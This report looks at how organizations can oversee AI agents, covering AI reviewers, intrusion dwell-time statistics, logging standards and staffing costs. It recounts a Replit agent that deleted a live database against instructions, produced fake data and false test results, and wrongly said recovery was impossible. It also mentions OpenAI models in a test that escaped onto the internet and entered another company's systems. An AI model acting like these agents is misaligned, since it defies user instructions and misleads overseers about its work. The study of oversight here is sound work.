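AI reviewers do much better when they have a list of specific things to check. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested a system called Sauron on 100 sessions in which an agent did office and household tasks, such as tracking spending. People had already judged each session against a set of about 26 written criteria. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 94% of the failures it reported.

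Sauron checks both the session record and the final state of the files and accounts the agent worked on. It accepts a claim only after a separate check against the original source. In one example, the agent said it had updated a spending report. The report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved added up to $1,832.48. Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while a simpler AI judge that saw only the agent's response scored 0.65.

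In another test, the researchers inserted faults into sessions and compared each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, but the first test gave similar results on unaltered sessions.

The retailer could write "a supervisor approved every refund above $50" as one of its criteria, but it would have to think of every criterion in advance. An AI reviewer that judged every criterion correctly would still miss that the agent had sent a customer's address to a stranger if no criterion covered it.

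### Whether AI removes the staffing limit

AI can do much of the reading and help the remaining human reviewers. If the retailer needed six people to handle its alerts at 20 minutes per alert, the time saving in the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment would reduce that to two or three people, though the experiment did not test alerts about office agents.

Thorough AI review can be expensive at scale. Sauron cost about $298 for 100 sessions, or $3 each, so reviewing the retailer's 10,000 daily sessions would cost about $30,000 a day, or $630,000 over a month of 21 working days. Employing 278 human reviewers at $10,000 a month each would cost about $2.8 million a month. The retailer could reduce the cost of AI review by using a shorter list of criteria, a cheaper model, or a simpler first check to select sessions for thorough review.

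Sauron would also give staff more work because of the same base-rate problem. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the retailer's harmless sessions, staff would have about 200 false alarms a day to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take 11 people.

Minor errors, however, may be so common that correct alerts overwhelm the staff. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 68% of 2,790 records from research agents. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 144 of their 148 records, though they had deliberately given the programming agent instructions that made mistakes more likely. Many errors were trivial, such as a badly formatted answer. If the retailer's sessions were similar, an AI reviewer that flagged every error could correctly report thousands of sessions a day. The reviewer would have to judge which errors mattered, as analysts already do with benign triggers.

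The reviewer may also make the same mistake as the agent. The classifier in auto mode is a Claude model, so it may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the Claude agent it checks. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps the agent from persuading it, but the two can still share a misunderstanding. Sanayei and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges can favor their own output. In their main test, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, which probably helps, but models from different companies can still miss the same problems. The retailer could estimate how often the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes by having people read a small random sample of the sessions the AI had passed.

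If an agent has issued forty refunds it shouldn't have, an AI reviewer can block the next one, but someone still has to decide whether to ask customers for the money back, correct the agent's instructions and find out who else was affected. At the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues found that staff took an average of 53 days to investigate a successful attack, even though they had discovered most attacks on the day the attacks began.

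## Incident records and the time taken to detect harm

Investigators of computer break-ins typically find that the intruder had access for about two weeks before anyone noticed. In espionage cases, it is typically four months. Unlike intruders, most AI agents do not hide what they do, so a deployer may notice within hours that an agent has deleted a database. A small mistake that an agent repeats every day is harder to notice and could continue for as long as a hidden intrusion.

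### Dwell time in 2025

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for other organizations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The median time from entry to detection, known as dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

The delay depended on who noticed the intrusion first. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, with a median dwell time of 9 days. In another 34%, an outsider told them, and the median was 25 days. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware groups do when they demand payment.

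Organizations found 52% of cases themselves, up from 43%, so the rise from 11 to 14 days does not mean that security teams got worse. Espionage groups, which stay hidden for much longer, made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed, twice the share in 2024. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

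Over a longer period, the median detection time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). However, better monitoring may not explain all of this improvement. In ransomware cases in 2025, victims learned of the attack from the attackers in 44% of cases and from their own staff or tools in 41%. Organizations would not get this kind of notice from a faulty agent.

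Intruders can go undetected for longer than an organization keeps its logs. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access to a network, they went undetected for an average of 393 days. An organization that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the first 303 days of the record by the time it found an intruder who had been there that long. With the AI Act's six-month minimum it would have lost about 210 days, and with the one-year minimum in the new US federal rules about 28. Only the 30-month rule that the US government withdrew in May would have covered the whole period. But keeping logs longer does not help if nothing recorded the entry, and these attackers often use network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor.

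Missing logs can also make an incident more expensive. Mandiant warns that an organization that cannot prove what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. In the refund example, if the retailer's agent emailed some customers' addresses to strangers and no record showed whose, the retailer might have to notify every customer the agent had dealt with.

Some groups of attackers specialize in breaking into systems and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, instead of selling the access later. The second group may not act immediately, so the damage may come later. But an analyst who spent 11.5 minutes on the first alert,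 the fastest of the earlier estimates, would finish long after a 22-second hand-off.

### Why IBM's and Verizon's figures differ

The delay is much longer in the latest edition of IBM's yearly study of data breaches. Organizations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to SecureWorld's summary, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers far more cases, but its key findings don't include a detection time.

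| | Mandiant | IBM | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated | 602 organizations that had data breaches | More than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 breaches |
| Source of the data | Its own investigations | Interviews | Almost 100 contributors, such as investigators, police and insurers, and public reports |
| Period | January–December 2025 | March 2025–February 2026 | November 2024–October 2025 |
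| Time to detect | Median of 14 days | Mean of 183 days, plus 64 to contain | None in the key findings |

IBM's 247 days include the time needed to contain the breach, so the figure to compare with Mandiant's 14 days is 183. Much of the remaining gap could arise because Mandiant reports a median and IBM a mean. If five companies found intruders after 3, 9, 14, 90 and 799 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. The median is a better guide to a typical case, but the mean is better for estimating total losses if the damage grows every day, because the longest cases then do most of the harm.

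The studies also cover different events. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the breaches in IBM's sample each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, so the sample would exclude an intrusion that a Mandiant client stopped before any data left. Investigators can also use logs to date a break-in, while interviewees may have to estimate when it happened.

In IBM's data, breaches that took less than 200 days to contain cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost an average of $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. That may overstate the effect of speed, because a large or complicated breach is likely to take longer to contain, and likely to cost more even if it is contained quickly.

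Verizon's report is more useful for learning how harm is discovered when there is no intruder. Nearly 9% of the breaches it covers resulted from errors. When an employee puts private data on a public server, customers typically discover it while searching for their own names. Databases left open to the internet are most often found by security researchers. In both cases the organization could have checked for itself, but an outsider usually noticed first.

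Verizon also reports that employees misusing access they legitimately have account for just under 4% of breaches. These breaches are hard to detect as they happen because the activity looks like ordinary work. Most of the employees meant no harm, and the most common motive was convenience (60%), as when someone emails company data to a personal account to work from home. An agent could easily do the same if an employee asked it to. Verizon found that simply reviewing employees' activity when they leave their jobs had caught numerous breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

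### Cases that nobody counts

All three reports leave out harm that nobody detected. Suppose intruders get into ten companies, and four find out after 14 days but the other six never do. The median dwell time in the reports would still be 14 days.

This selection effect can make better detection look worse. If one of the six companies improved its monitoring and found an intruder who had entered 400 days earlier, the average dwell time would rise. The average would fall if companies stopped finding their oldest intrusions.

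The figures also depend on which cases each company includes. Mandiant counts only attacks that it investigated, and small retailers are less likely to hire such a firm. Verizon's data come from many more sources, but the mix changes from year to year. Errors caused 25% of breaches in its 2024 edition and nearly 9% in its 2026 edition. Verizon has begun to collect more bulk data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which increases the share of deliberate attacks, so the fall does not necessarily mean that employees have become more careful.

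These reports could omit an agent's mistakes even when the deployer notices them. Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. If an agent deleted the retailer's order database, that could count as an incident but not a breach, and IBM's study would leave it out. Forty mistaken refunds would probably not appear in any of the three.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen access to an AI chat product

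In August 2025, attackers used an AI chat product's access to steal data from more than 700 organizations, according to SC Media (2025). The product, Drift, answers visitors on companies' websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. The connection used access tokens, which let one program use another without a person logging in. The attackers stole these tokens from Salesloft and used them to enter customers' Salesforce accounts.

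One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a detailed timeline. Cloudflare (2025) gives these times in UTC:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 9 | The attacker tests a Cloudflare customer's access token, which turns out to be invalid |
| August 12, 22:14 | The attacker enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists the types of data in it |
| August 13–14 | The attacker examines the support cases and how staff handle them |
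| August 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11 | The attacker starts an export, which copies the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
| August 17, 11:15 | The attacker deletes the export job |
| August 20 | Salesloft cuts Drift's connection to Salesforce for all customers |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies affected customers |

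Recording worked well enough for Cloudflare to reconstruct the attack almost to the second. It needed several kinds of record to do so:

- login records, to find out when the attacker entered and from which internet addresses
- records of each query, to see what the attacker looked at
- other traces of the export, because the attacker had deleted the job itself
- Cloudflare's own records of token checks, which showed the failed attempt on August 9
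- the text of the support cases, in which Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens and replaced them.

Drift's chat records would probably not have helped, because the attacker used the token to contact Salesforce directly. The evidence was in Salesforce, which the agent was allowed to use. A deployer could therefore keep a perfect session record of its agent and still miss a theft that used the agent's access.

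The records were accessible, but not easily. Cloudflare says logs of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to capture, though it considers them essential for security teams. Cloudflare is also a security company with its own threat researchers, and a small retailer with the same logs might have been unable to reconstruct the attack.

The attacker used the valid credential of Drift, the chat product, so investigators could not tell the theft from Drift's normal work by the credential alone. They could use other details, such as the internet address and the name of the software making the request.

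Review did not catch the attack before the data was stolen. Cloudflare began its response only when the two vendors contacted it, almost 11 days after the attacker entered and six days after the theft. That was still faster than Mandiant's 25-day median for cases that outsiders report.

To prevent the theft, Cloudflare would have needed an alert before the export. An alert about an unusually large export would have left less than three and a half minutes to act, while one about the first login from an unfamiliar address would have left four and a half days. Login alerts can be false, though, since a vendor may change its addresses for ordinary reasons. Once Cloudflare knew of the problem, it disabled the Drift connection. It also disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new credentials. A smaller company might find it hard to work without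 those products for several days.

### Memorial Healthcare System: a year of unread records

Memorial Healthcare System, which runs hospitals in South Florida, logged who opened patients' records but did not review the logs regularly. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patients' records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. In February 2017, Memorial agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle the matter with the department.

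The hospital system's own software logged the activity, so the recording and access conditions were met. The attribution condition was only partly met, because the records identified an account whose owner no longer worked at the doctor's office. The name on the account therefore did not show who was using it.

The main failure was in review. US health privacy rules required the organization to examine such records regularly, and it had identified the gap several times in its own risk assessments between 2007 and 2012. A shortage of analysts does not fully explain the failure, because a program could have compared each day's logins with a list of current staff without anyone judging whether a particular doctor needed a particular file. For this to work, though, the affiliated office would have had to report that the employee had left.

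Cancelling the login when the employee left would have prevented this misuse of the account, even if no one ever read the logs. The same applies to forgotten AI agents, such as the one from the retailer's holiday sale. A check for activity by retired agents would be easy to automate, but only if someone had recorded their retirement.

The case is old and concerns people rather than AI agents, but it is useful because it separates review from the other conditions. The organization did not look at the logs it had, so better logging would have made little difference.

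### Replit: an agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit ran a command that deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

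Lemkin noticed the loss himself, apparently within a day, and described it in public posts. He learned from his conversation with the agent that it had caused the loss by running the command against his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

In this case, all five conditions held to a useful degree. The conversation recorded what had happened, and Lemkin could read it. He knew which agent was responsible and was following its work closely. He could also respond. The agent told him he could not restore the database, but he tried Replit's restore function anyway and it worked. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

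The agent still had permission to change the live database, so good oversight after the event did not prevent the deletion. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that hold live data.

Lemkin also said that the agent had produced fake data and false test results, which hid faults in the application. Plausible false records are harder to notice than an empty database, because someone has to compare them with another source to find them.

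This is one customer's account of a small project, although Replit confirmed its central claim. Lemkin was also monitoring the agent unusually closely. An employee who left an agent running over a weekend might not have found the empty database until Monday.

### How far intrusion figures apply to agents

Intruders try to avoid detection, so their dwell times probably overstate how long deployers take to notice obvious damage by an agent. The attacker in the Cloudflare incident checked how many requests Salesforce would allow and later deleted evidence, which an ordinary office agent has no reason to do. If an agent deletes a database or takes a website offline, employees or customers will usually notice when they next try to use it.

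Quiet errors are better compared with the misuse of legitimate access. A North Korean IT worker logs in with a valid account and may do the job well enough to avoid suspicion. An agent that makes a mistaken refund also uses a valid account, and the refund looks like any other. The comparison is imperfect because the worker is deliberately deceiving the employer, but it shows that a security team can overlook activity for months when each action appears normal.

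A deployer that relies on complaints will find some kinds of error much sooner than others, because the people affected may have little reason to complain or may not know that anything went wrong. A customer is likely to complain if an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but has less reason to report a refund paid by mistake. A qualified applicant rejected by a hiring agent has no way to know that the agent misread the application.

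The table shows what the retailer would lose, at the earlier rate of $3,360 a day, if it took as long to notice harm from its refund agent as the organizations in these records did.

| Time to notice | Where the figure comes from | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Mandiant, intrusions that organizations found themselves | $30,240 |
| 25 days | Mandiant, intrusions that outsiders reported | $84,000 |
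| 122 days | Mandiant, espionage and North Korean IT workers | $409,920 |
| 183 days | IBM, mean time to identify a breach | $614,880 |
| 365 days | Memorial Healthcare System | $1,226,400 |

These examples are only illustrative. A retailer that compared its refunds with its sales every month would probably notice the problem within a few weeks, even if nobody read the agent's logs. Ordinary bookkeeping would not reveal that the agent was sending customers' addresses to the wrong people, because that costs the retailer nothing at first.

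Speed makes agents harder to oversee than most employees. The export from Cloudflare's account took less than four minutes, and an agent with similar access could copy or delete data just as quickly by mistake. Noticing this after one hour instead of 14 days would help the organization recover and notify customers, but it would not prevent the damage. For the refund agent, the same improvement would prevent almost all of the loss, because the harm builds up slowly.

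None of the three reports measures how long deployers take to notice harm by their own agents. The published results of the surveys of agent incidents include counts of incidents but not how long each lasted. Estimating this delay would require deployers to record when the agent first made the mistake, when someone noticed, and which record or complaint revealed it.

### AI-assisted attacks and the same staff

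The people who would review an agent's logs also have to handle a growing number of attacks that use AI. According to Mandiant, attackers increasingly use AI to study targets, deceive employees and write malicious software. This makes them more productive, but Mandiant says their tactics "still rely on exploiting fundamental security gaps to succeed".

Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people or groups that misused Anthropic's models for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques, for which researchers knew of at most one existing tool. The data cover only attackers Anthropic caught, so more skilful ones may be missing.

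Reports differ on AI's role in successful attacks. Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches in IBM's study involved AI, 56% more than a year earlier. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Both could be right, because they may classify the same breach differently. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a help desk to reset a password, IBM might count the breach as AI-enabled, while Mandiant might attribute it to the help desk's weak identity checks.

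Security teams have also fallen further behind on fixing software flaws. In Verizon's data, the median organization had 16 flaws to fix in 2025 from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 in 2024. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. At a small retailer, the IT administrator who installs these fixes may also be the person who would check the agent's logs.

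AI also helps defenders. SecureWorld reports that more than half of the organizations in IBM's study use AI agents to detect and contain threats, and that those using AI and automation extensively detected and contained them faster. This could free some staff time for reviewing office agents. But an analyst will reasonably investigate a possible intruder before a possibly mistaken refund, so refund alerts may wait longest when attacks are most frequent.

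## Ways to match oversight duties to capacity

A deployer that cannot keep up with its agents' records can add human or automated reviewers, or give its agents less work that needs review. For the retailer with 2,000 employees, a combination of measures could cut the number of reviewers needed from 278 to about two, but most sessions would then go unchecked by either people or software. The table shows which of the five conditions each option helps with and who would bear most of the cost.

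| Option | Conditions it helps with | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging by risk | Recording, review | Deployer, which has to sort its agents' tasks |
| Complete logs by default | Recording, access, attribution | Provider, and its customers if prices rise |
| Outside reviewers | Review, response | Deployer, through fees, or taxpayers |
| AI review with escalation to people | Review | Deployer |
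| Less need for review | Review, response | Deployer, whose agents become slower or less useful |
| Capacity test before deployment | Repairs none, but can reveal failures in all five | Deployer, and whoever runs the test |

### Logging by risk

A deployer can record risky tasks in full and routine ones briefly. The US government moved in this direction with M-26-14, after most agencies failed to meet a mandate to log almost everything. The draft European standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, also includes requirements for using risk management to decide which events to log, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by VDE, a German electrical engineering association.

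Nobody knows in advance which record an investigator will need. When attackers stole data from Cloudflare, one useful clue was a failed login attempt from three days before the break-in, which would have looked unimportant at the time.

Storage is cheap enough to avoid most of this problem. The retailer could store 30 days of its office sessions for about $15, so it has little reason to leave actions out. It can instead use risk to decide who reads a record and how long to keep it. Sensitive content is the main exception, because every stored copy of a customer's message could leak. VDE reports that a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reserves long-term storage for logs that a law or regulation requires. The retailer might keep the amount, time and approver of each refund for two years, but delete the customers' messages after six months.

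### Complete logs by default

Providers could include full session records in every plan, on by default and at no extra charge. A provider has to build the logging only once, while thousands of customers would otherwise each have to find the right setting. Microsoft gave customers with standard licenses more detailed logs after the 2023 intrusion, so the change is commercially possible. Retailers on Cowork's Team plan would benefit most, since they currently cannot get the results of tool calls.

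Logging everything by default would also leave copies of passwords and home addresses with companies that never asked for them and may not protect them well. A provider could limit this risk by having the ordinary log include only the facts that checks depend on, such as the amount and the approver, and storing the rest separately.

This option helps less when organizations run agents on their own computers. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the AI Act's logging article implicitly assumes a central provider. On personal hardware, the same person is provider, deployer and overseer. Developers of agent software could still turn logging on by default. China's national computer emergency team has called for a "complete operational log audit mechanism" in open-source agent software, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

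### The state of logging standards

If every product used the same log format, the retailer could combine logs from several companies without converting them. Two projects cover different parts of such a format, and neither is finished.

ISO/IEC 24970 describes what AI systems should log. Under the 2025 draft that VDE summarizes, a system makes log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring runs, and when a person intervenes. For an error, the log should include its severity, any retries and whether the system escalated the problem. The draft offers a sample data structure but sets no fixed format, so two products could follow it and produce incompatible logs.

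The ISO standard was in its final-draft stage by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). It entered its current step in that stage on August 28 (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*), and ISO does not appear to have published it since. According to Smith, the European standard builds on the ISO standard and connects it to the AI Act. A provider that follows an approved European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

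CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* page gives May 30, 2027 as the European standard's publication date. The logging duties for systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act apply about six months later, which leaves providers little time to redesign a product. The people drafting the standard also have little guidance on logging. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds that the Act leaves the details of logging to the standard, while the official request for the standard refers back to the Act.

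OpenTelemetry, the open project behind Cowork's event export, supplies the common field names. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June. On August 21 the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for a company that sells AI monitoring. They also don't guarantee that a record names the agent, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an agent's name only if the application provides one.

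Rival formats still use incompatible names for the same fields, according to the description of an October talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026). Groves, a Datadog engineer, describes teams that believed they were following version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions but were sending older or non-standard data. If the retailer's SIEM looked for refund amounts in one field and the agent product put them in another, the refund rule would never raise an alert, and the retailer might assume that nothing was wrong.

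Engineers also have to adapt each new toolkit for building agents to the conventions, which takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results, so adapting a toolkit may become quicker.

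A law that required a particular format would therefore be premature. Regulators could already require providers to let customers export complete records in some documented format. But even a perfect format would not link the records of different companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that existing audit methods assume one application and one transaction, while a task shared by several agents leaves logs in different organizations, whose clocks may disagree. The companies would also have to pass along a shared identifier for each task.

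### Outside reviewers

Organizations could share analysts to review their agents' records. The analysts could work for the agent's provider, a managed security firm that charges a fee, or a government service. Sharing helps most at night. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about 4.7 people, which costs $47,000 a month at the earlier assumption of $10,000 each. If 100 small retailers split the cost, each would pay $470. If each retailer had one alert every two days and each alert took 20 minutes to review, the analyst on duty would be busy for about 17 of every 24 hours.

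The evidence for this option is indirect. Many organizations already pay outsiders for security work, including 44% of the smallest British businesses, so a market exists. But this doesn't show that outsiders can spot an agent's mistakes. CISA is a precedent for a shared public service, but most federal agencies missed their logging deadline despite its help.

A company that reviewed records for thousands of others would hold a lot of their private information, and a single break-in could expose all of it. The attackers who stole Salesloft's access tokens reached more than 700 organizations that way. If a few large AI providers did the reviewing, they would also learn much about how other businesses work and have a reason to play down their own agents' errors.

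Deployers can reduce these risks by sending only flagged sessions, with names removed. VDE reports that the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Complete, exportable records would also help, because a retailer could then hire a reviewer that competes with its provider. With a government service, officials might use the records for other purposes, so it would be safer if companies chose which sessions to send.

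### AI review with escalation to people

An AI reviewer can read every session and pass the doubtful ones to staff. In the trials described earlier, AI reviewers caught far more than hurried people did, though Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped. The deployer pays for the computing, which would cost the retailer from about $250 a day with a cheap model to $30,000 a day for a thorough check of every session.

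Many checks don't need a language model. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) separate rules that a program can check by comparing fields from rules that need interpretation. A program can check whether a record names a human reviewer, but deciding whether a software change matches a request written in prose takes judgment. The retailer could compare all its refunds above $50 with supervisors' approvals every hour, at almost no cost and with few false alarms if both records were complete. It could then save the AI model for questions such as whether the agent had promised a customer something untrue.

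An empty alert queue could mean that the agent is doing well or that the AI reviewer is missing the agent's errors, so staff would still need to read a sample of the sessions the AI reviewer passed. Reading 20 sessions a day would take a little over half of one human reviewer's time.

### Less need for review

A deployer can also limit the harm an agent could do if an error goes unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to give agents only the permissions they need, require approval for high-impact actions, and make sure staff can reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

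A spending limit would be simple and effective for the retailer. Forty mistaken $84 refunds a day cost $100,800 over 30 days. If the payment system capped unapproved refunds at $500 a day, the retailer could lose at most $15,000 in that time, even if nobody read the logs. The system could also hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff could cancel mistakes. The Replit case supports this approach, since Lemkin could undo the deletion of the database.

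These limits make agents less useful, and approvals can become a bottleneck. In the survey that Strata Identity paid for, 69% of organizations required a person's approval before an agent accessed sensitive data, 68% before it changed systems and 62% before it made financial transactions (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). The Alliance warns that this kind of approval "doesn't scale cleanly".

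Zhao suggests approving a defined batch of actions once instead of confirming each one. A supervisor could approve 20 refunds together from a list of order numbers and amounts, and the payment system would reject any refund that did not match the list. The supervisor could then think about one decision instead of clicking through 20 prompts. The approval would also be better evidence because it covers exact amounts and is stored in a system outside the agent's control, although no record can prove that the supervisor understood the list.

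Technical limits can also fail. The Directorate issued its July advice after OpenAI models in a test of hacking ability found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for that test, so the incident is a poor guide to how an office agent behaves. Organizations still have good reason to keep some monitoring even when an agent's permissions look narrow.

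### Capacity tests before deployment

Under the sixth option, an organization could deploy an agent only after showing that it can oversee the agent. For example, an examiner might pick a random session from a trial period and give staff an hour to establish what the agent did, who asked for it, which permission it used and whether anyone checked its work. Requiring staff to stop the agent within the same hour would also test whether they can respond. The test would quickly reveal problems such as a shared login, a log export that nobody switched on or an administrator on holiday.

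The examiner should draw the cases from a record that the agent's own software does not write, such as the payment system's list of refunds. Otherwise, the examiner could never select a session that is missing from the agent's log. Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose the log lists 40 refunds, all with approval. The agent may have made only those 40, or it may have made a 41st without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only this log can show that every refund had approval.

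Signatures and hash chains protect log entries from later changes, but they do not reveal omissions or entries that were false when written. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into records kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over those records flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

A single successful reconstruction proves little. If staff can reconstruct a share p of all sessions, the chance that they pass n random draws is pⁿ:

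| Share they can reconstruct | Pass 1 draw | Pass 10 draws | Pass 29 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 5% |

An organization that passes all 29 draws can be about 95% confident that it can reconstruct at least 90% of its sessions. The test would take one reviewer up to 29 hours, or about five days, which the retailer can spare.

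Examiners can also test a general claim about an agent. Zhao proposes that the organization first fix four things: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. If the retailer claims that a supervisor approved every refund above $50 in November, there are three possible results:

- Contradicted: the payment system shows an $84 refund by the agent, and a complete approval history has no approval for it.
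- Supported: the payment system lists every refund, and each one above $50 matches an earlier approval for the same order and amount.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, for example because the approval history for November 12 is missing. The auditor then names the missing record.

One bad refund contradicts the claim, but supporting the claim requires complete records for the month. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and has not tested it in practice.

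A deployer could pass all these tests and still have nobody reviewing its agents' work, because finding a record on request is easier than noticing a problem unasked. To measure how well staff catch problems, the examiner can plant errors, as Anthropic did when it showed testers fake dangerous commands. The retailer might plant 20 mistaken refunds in a test account over a week, then record how many its staff found and how long they took.

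A test before deployment also cannot detect later changes, such as an update that removes refund amounts from an export. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a continuous check for programming agents. An agent's change to a program could not go into use without a signed record of the sessions that produced it, and a person would step in only when a policy required it. They describe the design but do not report it in operation. They acknowledge that a record with a valid signature may still be false or incomplete.

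### A tiered plan for the 2,000-employee retailer

Suppose the retailer sorts its 10,000 daily sessions into three risk tiers. Looking up an order might be in the lowest, changing customer records in the middle, and deleting data or making large payments in the highest.

| Tier | Sessions per day | Checks | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged only | 9,500 | Nobody reads the record unless a problem comes to light | None |
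| Screened | 450 | A program wrongly flags 1%, or about 4.5 sessions, at 70 minutes each | 5.3 hours |
| Prior approval | 50 | A person spends 5 minutes on each before the agent acts | 4.2 hours |

The total is about 9.4 hours a day, or 1.6 reviewers working six hours each. Approvals take up almost half of that time, although they cover only 0.5% of the sessions. Moving another 100 sessions into the approval tier would take 1.4 more reviewers, while moving them into screening would take only 0.2. The retailer therefore has to be strict about what needs approval. If its agents each day proposed 40 refunds above $50, only 10 of the 50 approval places would be left for other actions.

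The plan leaves 95% of sessions unchecked. If one session in 10,000 is bad and the bad ones are spread evenly, about 20 a month would go unread. Good sorting should make this number smaller, but some kinds of harm would tend to fall into the lowest tier:

- Small repeated errors. Forty mistaken refunds of $45 a day would stay below the approval limit and cost $37,800 over 21 working days.
- Leaks in routine messages. An agent could include another customer's address in an ordinary reply, at no immediate cost to the retailer.
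- Tasks that change along the way. An employee might ask an agent to tidy a supplier list, which sounds harmless, and the agent might delete half of it.
- Stolen access. A thief who uses the agent's credentials directly leaves no session record at all.

The retailer can handle tasks that change partway through by applying the tiers to actions as well as sessions, so that any deletion needs approval no matter how the task began. A daily limit on total refunds would contain small repeated errors. Reading a random 20 of the 9,500 sessions each day would bring the total needed to about 2.1 reviewers. If the forty refunds were in separate sessions, this sample would have an 8% chance of including at least one on any day and an 83% chance over a month. It would probably never include the session in which a single address leaked.

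A more accurate screening program would help more than reading sessions at random. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, the retailer could screen everything outside the approval tier and still need about 2.6 reviewers. All these figures are for reviewers working office hours, so approval requests made at night would wait until morning.

### Small firms

Some of these options are easier for a small firm because it has far fewer sessions to review. If a firm has ten employees who each start five sessions a day, an AI reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise one false alert every two days. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, that averages ten minutes a day. The firm could therefore have software screen every session, while the large retailer may have to choose which ones to screen.

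The shop's main difficulty is setting this up. In the smallest British businesses, the chief executive is most often responsible for security and may not know that an export exists or how to write a SIEM rule. Default settings therefore matter more for the shop than for a company with its own security team. If the provider turns on logging and the payment company limits refunds from the start, the owner gets some protection without configuring anything.

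A full capacity test would take too much of a ten-person shop's time, but the owner could trace one refund a month from the bank statement back to the customer's complaint. For a riskier agent, an IT contractor could run a longer test.

Legislators often relax rules for small businesses, but a small firm's agent can harm an individual as much as a large firm's can, for example by wrongly rejecting a job applicant. Requiring providers to supply records and safe limits would protect that applicant better than exempting the firm, and would cost the firm less than having to build its own monitoring. A shop that runs a downloaded model on its own computer has no provider, so this requirement would help it little.

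### Whether mandates create capacity

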